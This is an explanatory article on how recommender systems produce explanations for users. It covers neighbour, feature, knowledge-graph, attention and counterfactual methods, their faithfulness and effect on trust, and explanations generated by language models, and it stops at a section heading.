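# Explaining recommendations to users: methods, effects on trust, and commercial secrecy

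## What a recommender does and what an explanation of it is for

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks items for a user by predicted interest and, often, by its operator's other goals. Streaming services use one to fill the home screen with films, shops to suggest products, and social networks to order posts. Catalogues are far too large for anyone to look through, so the ranking largely determines what a person sees. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. The 80% figure comes from a 2015 company paper.

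An explainable recommender also tells the user why it recommended an item. *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability* (Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim, 2023) describes such systems as giving a rationale for their outputs that people can understand. This description doesn't specify whether the rationale must be the true one or how it should benefit the user.

### From records to a list

A recommender works from records of what people have done. Some are explicit, such as star ratings or a thumbs-up. Others are implicit, such as purchases, searches and minutes watched, from which the operator infers interest. The software uses these records to give each item a score that estimates how much the user would like it, or how likely they are to play or buy it. It then displays the highest-scoring items in order. Large services have usually split this work between several models. One selects candidates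 from the catalogue, another ranks them, and a last one rearranges the ranking before the user sees it.

A score rarely measures liking alone. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix converts behaviour into the rewards that train its models. A series binge-watched in one night earns more than a film watched for ten minutes, and a title the user saw and abandoned earns a negative reward. The company tunes these rewards to track long-term satisfaction, and Aridor and colleagues call plays and thumbs proxies for whether members keep their subscription. Product and business rules then restrict what the finished page may contain. A ranking's business logic consists of the rules, weights and commercial goals that shape it besides the user's interest, and a full answer to "why am I seeing this?" would have to include them.

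### Three ways to predict interest

Content-based recommendation predicts interest from the features of items the user liked before, so somebody has to describe the items first. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Pandora, an internet radio service where a trained analyst scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics and software used the scores to match listeners with songs. Such descriptions take time and money, but the features have names, so recommendations are easy to explain. For example, a listener could be told that a song has the acoustic guitar and slow tempo they usually like.

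Collaborative filtering predicts a user's interest in an item from the behaviour or ratings of many users, and needs no description of the items. One version finds people whose past ratings resemble Joe's and recommends what they liked. If three such people all liked *Saving Private Ryan* and two of them liked *Dune*, it recommends *Saving Private Ryan* first. Another version compares items instead of people. To predict Joe's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, it finds the films that tend to get similar ratings from the same viewers, keeps those Joe has rated, and averages his ratings of them, giving more weight to the closer matches. Suppose he gave five stars to a film with a similarity of 0.8 and two stars to one with a similarity of 0.2. The prediction is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 4.4 stars. The method has no data on a new film or a new user, which engineers call the cold start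 problem. Few users would follow the arithmetic, but the logic is fairly easy to put into words, such as "people like you loved this" or "this resembles things you loved".

A latent factor model describes users and items by learned numbers with no names or obvious meaning. Each film and each user gets a list of the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. To estimate how well a film and a user match, the software multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Koren and colleagues add a baseline for the film and the user. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above average and Joe rates 0.3 below it, the baseline is 3.9. Suppose there are only two factors, on which Joe has 1.2 and −0.5 and the film has 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.6 and −0.2, so the match adds 0.4 and the prediction is 4.3. To find the numbers, the software compares its predictions with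 known ratings and adjusts every list to reduce the squared error, with a penalty on large values so that the model does not fit the known ratings too closely.

Latent factor models are the hardest of the three to explain because nobody decided what Joe's 1.2 stands for. The model recommends a particular film because its sum came out higher than those of other films, and Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation*, consider that hardly an acceptable thing to tell a user. Some factors can be interpreted. When Koren and colleagues plotted films by the two strongest factors in Netflix's ratings, one axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from formulaic mainstream films to quirky independent ones. But people supplied those labels afterwards, by looking at where familiar films appeared on the plot. Other factors may be impossible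 to label, and the score adds up all the factors.

The weights in a neural network have no obvious meaning either, and there are many more of them. In a live test, Wang and colleagues replaced Netflix's whole chain of models with a single transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It has about 200 million parameters and builds the homepage one row and one title at a time.

### Local and global, faithful and merely plausible

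A local explanation gives a reason for one particular recommendation, and a global explanation describes how the system works in general. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes illustrate both with a phone shop in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*. If the shop tells a customer that it suggests a phone because they asked for a light one, the explanation is local. If it says that it counts phones under 150 grams as light, or that it generally recommends what similar customers liked, the explanation is global. A customer could know both of those facts without knowing why the shop suggested this particular phone.

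Explanations shown next to an item are usually local. They link the user to the item through an intermediary, because the user has not tried the item yet. *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* (Vig, 2010) sorts these intermediaries into other items (as in "Because you watched X"), other people, and features of the item.

A faithful explanation names what produced the recommendation. A justification gives a reason to like the item, which need not be the reason the system chose it. *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's (2015) account of their own company's product, shows how "Because you watched X" can be either one.

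At the time, an algorithm computed a ranked list of similar titles for every video in the catalogue, and each list was the same for all members. A "Because You Watched" row drew on the list for one video the member had seen. The label was accurate in that similarity to that video made those titles candidates, but it left out the role of other algorithms. These used estimates of what the member would enjoy to choose which such rows appeared on the page and which of the similar titles the member saw.

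Elsewhere on the same page, separate software selected what Netflix called evidence, the facts displayed beside a title. It might show that a film had won an Oscar or that it resembled something the member had recently watched, whichever seemed more helpful. A film could truly be similar to X even though that similarity played no part in the choice, because a different ranker, which blended personal signals with popularity, had put the film there. To a viewer, the message about similarity would look much the same as the label on the row for X. If one transformer picks every row and title, that label no longer describes a step the software carried out, unless some rule confines the row to titles similar to X.

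Justifications can still be useful. "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide even when collaborative filtering made the pick, and Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, use this point to distinguish a helpful reason from a transparent one. The difference matters when the user wants to act on the reason. Suppose someone tires of a row of suggestions labelled as similar to X and deletes X from their history. If similarity to X produced the row, it disappears. If the software added the label after choosing the films, the same film may well come back the next day with a different reason, such as its Oscar.

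### Where the idea came from

Programs gave reasons for their advice well before recommenders were common. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on infections by applying rules supplied by specialists. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result from a laboratory stain) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. When the program asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. Typing HOW showed the rules or earlier answers that had established a fact.

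Physicians could also ask about a conclusion in ordinary words. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces the program's reply when asked how it knew that a certain organism was *E. coli*. The reply cites the physician's earlier answer, which gave that identification a certainty of 0.3, and three rules that had raised the figure to 0.74. MYCIN treated a question as local, meaning about the current patient, only if it named a particular organism or culture. It answered global questions, such as whether blood is a sterile site, from its general knowledge.

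These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program printed the rules it had run, but that did not make them sufficient. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, traces a large group of poor answers to knowledge the rules lacked about why their conclusions follow from their conditions. A student could therefore read a rule without learning the medical reasoning behind it.

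The developers gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Early on, one of the team, Edward Shortliffe, had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code so that he could find faults, and the group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Persuasion was a legitimate aim because physicians are morally and legally responsible for the treatment, so they must understand why the advice is appropriate and sometimes need persuading that it is. Someone choosing a film has no such responsibility, and the seller may gain from the choice whether or not it was a good one.

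### Seven aims, and how they collide

For recommenders, Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims that an explanation can serve.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "Viewers with ratings like yours liked this" |
| Scrutability | Let the user tell the system it is wrong | A button to discount an old purchase |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | A note on how sure the prediction is |
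| Effectiveness | Help the user decide well | "Slow, three hours long, superbly acted" |
| Persuasiveness | Convince the user to try or buy | "Winner of four Oscars" |
| Efficiency | Help the user decide faster | "Same camera, but lighter and cheaper" |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | A familiar, readable layout |

Scrutability, the least self-explanatory of these, means that users can correct the system. Vig gives the hypothetical example of Fred, whose high ratings for many zombie films lead the system to infer that he likes them. He saw them as a child and has lost interest, so he needs a way to say so. Software makes a similar mistake when it treats a gift as evidence of the buyer's own taste. Jannach and colleagues point to Amazon, which told customers "Because you bought" and let them say whether that purchase should count in future. Researchers have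 given such controls little attention. A review of over 200 papers on explanations found seven that focused on scrutability.

An explanation can do well on one aim by doing badly on another, and the clearest example is persuasiveness and effectiveness. A persuasive explanation gets the user to choose the item, while an effective one helps the user judge correctly whether the item suits them. Tintarev and Masthoff measure effectiveness with a method from Bilgic and Mooney. The user rates an item from the explanation alone, tries it, and rates it again. The smaller the difference between the two ratings, the more effective the explanation.

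An explanation can persuade a user to try an item without helping her judge whether she will like it. For example, a viewer who reads "Starring your favourite actor" might expect to give a dull thriller five stars, then give it two after watching it, a gap of three. If she had read "Weak plot, and the star has ten minutes on screen", she might have expected two stars and watched something else. A company that counted viewings would keep the first explanation, and user studies have found that persuading users and helping them judge accurately conflict in practice. For the same reason, the number of recommendations that people accept measures persuasion unless they already know the items.

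Showing users how a recommender works may raise or lower their trust, depending on what they think of its methods. For example, a user who learns how much a "personal" ranking depends on general popularity could reasonably think less of it.

### Trust, and two kinds of acceptance

Trust is the user's belief that the system is competent and reliable. The aim of increasing trust does not take into account whether the system deserves it. Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. For example, a member of a streaming service might have spent hundreds of evenings watching crime series but seen only one documentary. With calibrated trust, she would readily follow the service's crime suggestions and treat its documentary suggestions as guesses. An explanation that made her equally confident in both would increase her trust but make it poorly calibrated.

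Users can also rely too little on recommendations. Jannach and colleagues note that users who get no explanation may suspect that the recommendations mostly serve the seller's profit, and may then ignore good ones. In their updated survey of the field, *Beyond Explaining Single Item Recommendations*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2022) list over-reliance and under-reliance among the topics that still need work.

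Acceptance can refer to a recommended item or to the system that recommends it. A user accepts an item by acting on the recommendation, such as by playing the film, buying the camera or adding the suggested contact, and accepts a system by being willing to use it and to keep using it. MYCIN's developers were concerned with acceptance of the system, because they feared that physicians would not consult a program whose reasoning they could not inspect. A shop that counts clicks on a recommended product is measuring acceptance of the item.

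Accepting a recommended item does not require much trust in the service. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another film and may start one out of boredom, while a member who trusts the service completely may turn down a good suggestion because she is in the wrong mood for it. Jannach and colleagues warn that users who keep getting recommendations of little relevance eventually stop relying on them or leave the platform. An explanation that persuades people to make repeated poor choices could therefore raise acceptance of items for months while reducing acceptance of the system.

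## How reasons are computed from a recommender

Some recommenders reach their results in steps that a person can follow, and the software can report one of those steps as the reason. Others run on thousands or millions of unnamed numbers, so a separate program has to work out a reason after the recommendation is made. Zhang and Chen compare this to the way people decide first and look for a justification later. Either kind of reason can be right or misleading, and the most useful check is to remove the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes.

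### Neighbours: "because you liked A"

Item-based collaborative filtering is the simplest case. Ana has given film A 5 stars, B 4 and C 2. She has not seen film D, whose similarity to them is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Her predicted rating for D is the average of her three ratings, weighted by similarity:

(0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) = (4.0 + 2.0 + 0.2) / 1.4 = 4.43

Film A supplies 4.0 of the 6.2, or 65%, so the service tells Ana that it recommends D "because you liked A". The calculation requires only her ratings and a table of similarities, and it produces a ranking of films she already knows.

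We can test the label by deleting one rating and repeating the arithmetic. The result depends on what else the service could show, so we assume the only other candidate is film E, which is similar to B and to nothing else Ana has rated. E's prediction is therefore her rating of B, 4.0, which is lower than D's, so the service recommends D. Without A, D's prediction falls to 3.67 and the service recommends E instead, so the label passes the test. Without B, D's prediction rises to 4.67, although B supplied 32% of the sum.

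| Film | Ana's rating | Similarity to D | Share of the sum | Share of the weight | Prediction for D without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.8 | 65% | 57% | 3.67 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 32% | 36% | 4.67 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 3% | 7% | 4.62 |

The two measures disagree because the prediction is an average, and a rating raises an average only if it is above that average. B's four stars are below 4.43, so B slightly lowers D's predicted rating. The share of the sum includes the 2.0 that B adds to the numerator but ignores the 0.5 that it adds to the denominator. Deleting a film with rating r and similarity s changes a prediction p by s × (p − r) / (S − s), where S is the sum of all the similarities. For B, the change is 0.5 × 0.43 / 0.9, or +0.24.

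Deleting items one at a time can also miss the reason for a recommendation, because sometimes only a set of items explains it. Suppose Ana had also given five stars to a sequel of A, with the same similarity of 0.8 to D. D's prediction would then be 4.64. Deleting either A or its sequel would leave it at 4.43, still ahead of E, so neither film would appear to matter. Deleting both would lower it to 3.67, behind E.

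Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the problem. The software adds Ana's ratings one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. If it starts from her mean rating, which also happens to be 3.67, A adds 1.25 stars, B adds 0.25 and C takes away 0.73, for a prediction of 4.43. B now counts in D's favour because four stars is better than Ana's average. It lowers the prediction only when A has already been added.

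Shapley values can take a long time to compute because the number of combinations doubles with every extra rating. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven explanation methods. On music ratings from Yahoo, SHAP, which uses Shapley values, took 1.25 seconds per explanation, while the fastest method that needed no training in advance took 0.03 seconds.

However the software measures importance, a neighbour-based reason doesn't explain the similarity score itself. Ana learns that D resembles A, but not why the score is 0.8. The score comes from other people's ratings and may reflect only that both films came out in the same month.

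### Features taken from reviews

A reason such as "good battery" requires data about product features, and shops have plenty of it in their customers' reviews. *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Explicit Factor Model, which combines that text with a latent factor model.

The software begins by extracting triples from the reviews, each with a feature, an opinion and a sentiment, such as "battery, long-lasting, positive". From these it fills two tables. One records how much each user cares about each feature, and the other how well each product does on it. Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, give the formulas, in which N is the top of the rating scale (usually 5):

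User's interest = 1 + (N − 1) × (2 / (1 + e^(−t)) − 1), where t is how often the user mentions the feature

Product's quality = 1 + (N − 1) / (1 + e^(−t × s)), where t is how often reviews of the product mention the feature and s is the average sentiment

A user who has mentioned batteries once gets an interest score of 2.85, and one who has mentioned them three times gets 4.62. The quality formula favors products that many people discuss, because t × s is the number of compliments minus the number of complaints if each mention counts as +1 or −1. A phone whose battery drew 55 compliments and 45 complaints therefore scores 5.0, while a phone with only two reviews, both praising its battery, scores 4.5.

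Most cells in the two tables are empty, because few people write about many features. The model fills them by factorisation, the method it also uses for ratings. It learns a list of numbers for every user, product and feature, and part of each user's and product's list has to reproduce the feature tables as well as the ratings. The remaining numbers have no names and absorb whatever the features miss. The ranking score then combines the two:

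Score = α × (sum of interest × quality over the user's k favourite features) / (k × N) + (1 − α) × predicted rating

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the features count. For example, if a user's two favourite features are battery (4.5) and screen (4.0), and a phone scores 4.0 on battery and 3.0 on screen, the feature part is (4.5 × 4.0 + 4.0 × 3.0) / 10 = 3.0. If the predicted rating is 4.2 and α is 0.5, the phone's overall score is 3.6. The explanation fills a template with the user's favourite feature on which the phone scores highest: "You might be interested in battery, on which this product performs well." The model can also generate advice against a product by naming a feature on which the product does badly.

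In online experiments, Zhang, Lai and colleagues found that these explanations gave both the recommendations and the warnings more influence on what people bought. The explanations were persuasive, but the battery may not be why the phone was recommended, because the predicted rating also depends on unnamed factors and the template mentions only one feature.

Tan and colleagues tested whether a recommendation depended on the feature named in its explanation. They set that feature to zero for every product, rebuilt the user's top five and checked whether the recommended product dropped out. With the Explicit Factor Model, it dropped out in 32% of cases for phones, 10% for CDs, 8% for electronics and 6% for both e-books and local businesses on Yelp. When they instead kept the named feature and set all the others to zero, the product stayed in the top five in 41% to 82% of cases. The named feature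 was often enough to keep the product in the top five, but the product's other features were usually enough without it.

Feature-based reasons can also be fragile. *Stability of Explainable Recommendation* (2024) reports that they degraded when noise was added. On electronics reviews, it found that models with explicit factors were much more vulnerable than the others and lost their ability to explain as the noise grew.

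### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. For example, it might record that a customer bought a camera, that a company made the camera, and that the same company makes a tripod. The chain of links from the customer to the tripod can be read as a reason for recommending the tripod. Some systems pick the product first and then look for a chain. Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, wanted the search for a chain to produce the recommendation itself.

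The graphs came from four Amazon product categories and linked users, products, brands, categories and words from reviews. The software first learns a list of numbers for every user, product and type of link, such that adding a user's list to the list for "bought" gives a result close to the lists of the products that the user has bought. These lists give a score for any pair of user and product. The software then trains a program, by trial and error, to walk through the graph. The program starts at the user, chooses among at most 250 links at each step and stops after three steps. If it ends on a product, its reward is that product's score divided by the highest score of any product for the user. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

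To make recommendations, the trained program samples 125 or 200 paths per user. In the phone category, about 94% of these paths ended on a product, compared with 87% for CDs and just under half for clothing and beauty. The program keeps the most likely path to each product as the explanation and ranks the products by reward.

That last step limits what the path can explain. The reward depends on the user and the product, not on the route the program took. The path therefore explains how the product became a candidate, but the product's place in the list comes from unnamed numbers. Netflix's "Because you watched X" similarly described only one stage of the selection. Xian and colleagues write that their explanations directly reflect how the system reaches its decisions, which is true of the search but only partly true of the ranking.

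The method lost little accuracy. On NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more credit to hits near the top, it beat the best of seven rival recommenders by 4% for CDs, 16% for phones, 24% for beauty and 65% for clothing. A simpler system that ranked products directly by learned lists of this kind and added paths afterwards scored slightly higher.

Using paths as explanations has several problems. The training relies on a set of permitted path patterns, and *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) argues that writing them takes time and expert knowledge and can be infeasible for long paths. Review words connect almost everything to everything else, since the average phone in the data had links to more than 1,700 of them before filtering. Many paths also run through other customers. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) points out that a user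 who follows only a few people could often guess which of them bought the item, and that suppressing such paths would leave explanations that no longer match the true cause. A real connection can also be a poor reason. In the paper's example, a shop recommends a baby stroller to a customer because someone else who rated the same men's hair paste also liked the stroller.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

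Many neural recommenders contain attention layers. These give each item in the user's history a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combine the items in those proportions. The weights are easy to read off, so designers have used them as reasons, for example by telling the user that a film was recommended because of the film in their history with the largest weight.

An attention weight shows how strongly an item counts but not whether it raises or lowers the score. Ana's case is an example, because the neighbour formula is a very simple attention layer. Dividing the similarities by 1.4 gives weights of 0.57 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.07 for C, and the prediction is the average of her ratings with those weights. B has more than a third of the total weight, but it lowers the score.

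Quite different weights can also produce the same prediction. If the weights were 0.81 for A, 0 for B and 0.19 for C, the prediction would still be 4.43, but an explanation based on the weights would leave out B. In a real network, the weights apply to lists of unnamed numbers rather than star ratings. Later layers transform the combined list further, and information about an item can reach the output without passing through the attention layer.

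Tan and colleagues class attention weights as associative signals and criticize methods built on them for seldom considering what would happen if the values were different. The weights are still useful as a first guess. Film A has the largest weight and is also decisive, but we have to delete it to establish that it is decisive.

### Checking a complex model against a simple one

When a recommender has no readable steps, one option is to train a simple recommender alongside it, such as a set of association rules like "people who like A and B also like D". The complex model still chooses the items, and if a rule leads to the same item, the user sees that rule. *How to make latent factors interpretable by feeding Factorization machines* (2019) describes a method that derives such rules from a matrix factorisation model to interpret its recommendations.

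Researchers usually judge the simple model by its fidelity, the share of the complex model's recommendations that the simple one can reproduce. If the complex model recommends ten films and the rules yield seven of them, fidelity is 70%. The other three films get no explanation, and they may well be the ones that most need it, because simple patterns cannot account for them.

A rule with high fidelity can still give the wrong reason, because two models can recommend the same item for different reasons. A latent factor model might recommend D to nearly everybody because D is popular, while a rule links D to A because most people have seen both. Ana would read "because you liked A", although deleting A would not change the recommendation. Explainable matrix factorisation tries to prevent this during training by moving a user's list of numbers closer to an item's list when the user's neighbours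 liked that item. This makes agreement with a neighbour model more likely but doesn't guarantee that the neighbours caused any particular recommendation.

A variant, LIME-RS, explains one recommendation at a time. It creates many copies of the user's history, each with some items missing, and records the score the complex model gives the recommended film for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores and presents the items with the largest weights as the reasons. LIME-RS can do this without access to the model's internals, as long as it can query the model many times.

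Nguyen and colleagues tested how well such weights rank the items in a user's history by deleting a tenth of the history at a time and measuring how often the recommended item stayed in the user's top three. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, it stayed in 15% of the steps when deletion began with the films LIME-RS ranked most important and in 60% when it began with the least important, so the ranking was informative. On Amazon fashion purchases the two figures were nearly equal, at 14.7% and 15.0%. The average customer there had bought only five or six items, which left little to learn from.

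### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation uses the result of a deletion test as the explanation. Let H be the user's history and R(H) the item the recommender ranks first. The task is to find the smallest set E within H for which R(H without E) is a different item. The result is easy to state in a sentence. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a user who gets *John Wick* because she liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would otherwise have got *Mean Girls*.

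For Ana the search is short. Deleting A moves D out of first place, while deleting B or C does not, so the smallest set is A alone. In the version with the sequel, it is A and the sequel together. But a history of n items has 2^n subsets, about a thousand for ten items and about 10^30 for a hundred, so trying them all is not feasible for long histories.

PRINCE avoids this for recommenders that work on a graph. Picture a surfer who starts at the user, follows links at random and at each step has a 15% chance of jumping back to the start. A product's score is the share of time that the surfer spends on it, which engineers call its personalised PageRank. Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that, against any one rival, each of the user's actions contributes a fixed amount to the recommended product's lead:

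Contribution of an action = weight of its link × (recommended product's score − rival's score)

Here both scores are for a surfer who starts from the item the user acted on, in a graph without the user's actions. Deleting some actions rescales the remaining contributions by a common factor, which doesn't change whether their total is positive. The software can therefore sort the actions by contribution and delete them from the largest down until the total is no longer above zero. It does this for every rival and keeps the smallest set of deleted actions.

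In the smallest example, the user has two actions, which contribute +0.095 and −0.022. The total is positive, and the recommended product leads its rival by 0.160 to 0.085. Deleting the action with the larger contribution leaves −0.022, and the rival then leads by 0.110 to 0.078. The time needed to sort the actions by contribution grows with the number of rivals multiplied by n log n, where n is the number of actions. Computing the scores takes additional time.

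On Amazon data, with the next few items on the user's list as possible replacements, PRINCE had to delete 3.41 actions on average to change the recommendation. A rule that first deletes the actions contributing most to the recommended product's own score, the graph version of Ana's 65%, needed 4.62. So in real data too, choosing actions by their share of the score makes explanations longer than necessary. Explanations also get shorter when more items can replace the recommendation. They averaged 5.09 actions with the top three items as candidates and 1.80 with the top twenty, since a larger set is more likely to contain an item with a close score. The search took under a millisecond when the scores were computed in advance and about a minute when they weren't. Crowd workers rated the explanations slightly more useful than paths, at 1.91 against 1.78 on a three-point scale.

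The result also depends on which changes the search allows. PRINCE deletes actions. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) changes ratings instead. In its example, the user would have to give *Pulp Fiction* at least four stars before the system recommended *Kill Bill*. If Ana had given A four stars instead of five, D's predicted rating would be 3.86 and E would win. Deleting B does nothing for E, but raising Ana's rating of B from four stars to five would also make E win, because E's prediction would rise to 5.0 and D's only to 4.79. Both changes involve one film and one star, and either would make a correct explanation.

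### Changing the product instead of the user

CountER, the method that Tan and colleagues proposed, leaves the user's history alone and asks how much worse the product would have to be. It needs the same two tables of interest and quality that the Explicit Factor Model starts from, and a recommender that takes them as input. The search looks for a list of reductions, Δ, with one entry per feature:

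Minimise (sum of the squared reductions) + γ × (number of features reduced), so that the product's new score ≤ the score of the item in place K + 1

K is the length of the recommendation list, five in the experiments, so the condition requires the product to drop off the list. γ sets how much weight the search gives to changing few features over making small reductions. Standard optimisation can't handle a count of features or a hard condition, so the software replaces the count with the sum of the reductions' sizes, and the condition with a penalty that grows while the product's score is too high. The product is then no longer guaranteed to leave the list, so the software has to check each answer before showing it.

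In a made-up example, a user's interest in screen, battery and price is 4.0, 5.0 and 3.0, and a phone's quality on them is 4.5, 3.0 and 3.0. Multiplying interest by quality gives 18, 15 and 9, for a total score of 42. Ordinary feature matching would give the screen as the reason for the recommendation because it contributes the most to the score, even though every competing phone has a better screen. CountER gives the battery, because lowering its quality from 3.0 to 2.1 is enough to remove the phone from the recommendations.

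The battery is a better answer than the screen, but this example also shows a bias. When the score is a plain weighted sum, the smallest change to a single feature is nearly always to the one the user cares about most, because each point lost there lowers the score the most. Lowering the total by the same 4.5 would take a drop of 1.13 in the screen rating or 1.5 in the price rating. This user would therefore see "battery" next to almost any phone, including those with mediocre batteries. CountER's experiments used a neural network, in which a feature's effect can vary from product to product, so the bias may be weaker there.

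CountER found an explanation for 86% to 100% of recommendations, depending on the dataset, when it could use several features, and its explanations had 2.79 features on average. Limited to one feature, it found explanations for 63% to 95%. In the deletion test, where the Explicit Factor Model did poorly, CountER's single features proved necessary in 34% to 74% of cases. Its lead isn't surprising, because it searches for what this test measures.

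A second comparison checked CountER's explanations against the features that users later praised in their own reviews. When CountER chose a single feature from those the user had mentioned before, it matched the review in 41% of cases for e-books and 13% for Yelp. It matched more often than earlier methods in most comparisons, but the features that influence the model's recommendation are often not the ones that please the customer.

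### How the methods compare, and what came in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, each counterfactual method came with its own test. Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions on three datasets and six recommenders. The table gives results for a latent factor model. A method succeeded if its changes moved the recommended item out of the user's top three.

| Method | Success on MovieLens | Average number of deletions | Success on Yahoo music | Average number of deletions |
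|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 14% | 10.3 | 17% | 4.0 |
| ACCENT | 18% | 1.0 | 27% | 0.9 |
| LXR | 81% | 11.2 | 71% | 2.5 |

ACCENT applies PRINCE's question to neural recommenders. It uses influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a model's predictions would have differed without certain training data. LXR trains a separate network in advance to score the importance of every item in a user's history, and its explanation is the items that score above 0.5.

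The low figures for PRINCE and ACCENT understate their performance, because both methods stop as soon as another item takes first place, and the displaced item may remain second. PRINCE's proof applies to recommenders that use PageRank, not to latent factor models. LXR succeeds, but it needs eleven deletions on MovieLens, which would make a long explanation to display with a film. After training, it takes about 0.002 seconds per explanation.

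No method performed best in every test. On a recommender that uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, LIME-RS did much better than LXR. Recommenders built on the whole graph of users and items were even harder to explain. On MovieLens, C2Explainer removed the item from the top three in 98% of cases, but it altered an average of more than 222,000 links in a dataset of 575,000 interactions, too many for anyone to act on. UNR-Explainer altered about one link but succeeded in only 19% of cases. On the Yahoo data, several graph methods ran out of memory, and the rest took between three and a half and sixteen minutes per explanation.

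Yu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, argues that searching for the smallest change that crosses an overall threshold often produces factually wrong explanations. Yu's method, CoCountER, partly swaps features between two products to explain why one ranks above the other. This suits shoppers, who usually choose between a few items. Stratigi and Bikakis (2026), in *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals*, extend the search to recommendations for several people at once, and list earlier work on "why-not" questions about items the system left out. Other work uses diffusion to find minimal changes, and *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to turn the changes into prose.

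Nearly all of these counterfactual searches have two limits. First, they keep the trained model fixed while they change its input, as Nguyen and colleagues do throughout their benchmark. A real service retrains its model, so a user who deletes the films named in an explanation may not get the promised replacement a week later. Second, they examine only the model that predicts interest. If business rules reorder that model's output before the page appears, a counterfactual can be correct about the prediction but wrong about what the user sees. Only the operator can run the search on all the software that produces the page.

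### From a computed reason to a display

The same computed reason can be displayed in many forms. Zhang and Chen list similar users or items, radar charts, sentences, word clouds, histograms of other people's ratings, highlighted regions of a product photo, and names of friends who liked the item. The data often determine the form, since a neighbour method yields items or people while a review-based one yields features. Systems long built sentences from templates and increasingly generate them with language models. Users react differently to each form, and a display can mislead even when the computation is correct. A bar chart of Ana's 65%, 32% and 3% would show the arithmetic accurately, but most people would take it to mean that B helped get film D recommended to her.

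## Explanations written by language models, and whether they are true to the system

A template can name the wrong film, but it can only say what its slots allow. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write any sentence about any product, and its explanation can fail in two ways. It may be false about the item or the user, such as when it praises the wool in an acrylic sweater. It may also be true but give reasons that didn't produce the recommendation. Most automatic checks look for false statements, so they miss the second kind of failure.

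### Learning to write from reviews

One approach uses customers' reviews as example explanations. Developers train a model to take the IDs of a user and an item and reproduce what that user wrote about the item. PETER, which Li, Zhang and Chen published in 2021, did this with a transformer trained from scratch. Later systems start from a pretrained language model. PEPLER adapts GPT-2, and XRec gives a Llama model the numerical representations of the user and the item that collaborative filtering has learned. *Retrieval-Augmented Recommendation Explanation Generation with Hierarchical Aggregation* (2025) describes a prompt that also contains written profiles of both and a selection of relevant reviews.

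The model can hardly avoid making things up here, because it has to predict what a person would say about a product they haven't tried. Reviews are also poor evidence of motives. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) points out that a Google Maps review may record what someone thought after visiting a place, not why they went. And reviewers don't know how the ranking software works, so even perfect predictions of their reviews wouldn't show why the recommender chose an item. *FIRE* (2025) criticises the field for treating reviews as the correct explanations anyway.

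*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) gives an example of what a reference explanation can leave out. A customer writes that she got a sweater for her sister, that the material feels cheap, that she has bought from the brand for years, that the size is right and that the design is cute. The researchers' software removes what it classifies as noise and produces a reference explanation saying that the user would like the design, may dislike the material and seems indifferent to the sizing. The explanation omits the gift and her loyalty to the brand, the two facts that bear on why she bought the sweater.

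Kabongo and Guigue used such references to test six models on five categories of Amazon products. They split each generated text into single statements and had a language model judge whether the reference supported them. The reference supported 4% to 33% of the statements, depending on the model and category. XRec scored best in four of the five categories and reached 33% on sports goods. In a second test, which compared statements in pairs, XRec's statements contradicted the reference more than they agreed with it in four categories.

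These figures probably exaggerate how much of the text is false. A true remark counts as unsupported if the reviewer didn't mention it, and an average review yields only about five statements. The models are also old, since XRec ran on Llama 2 from 2023. A stronger model would have more information about sweaters, but its account of what this customer will think of this one would still be a guess.

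### Explaining another program's choice

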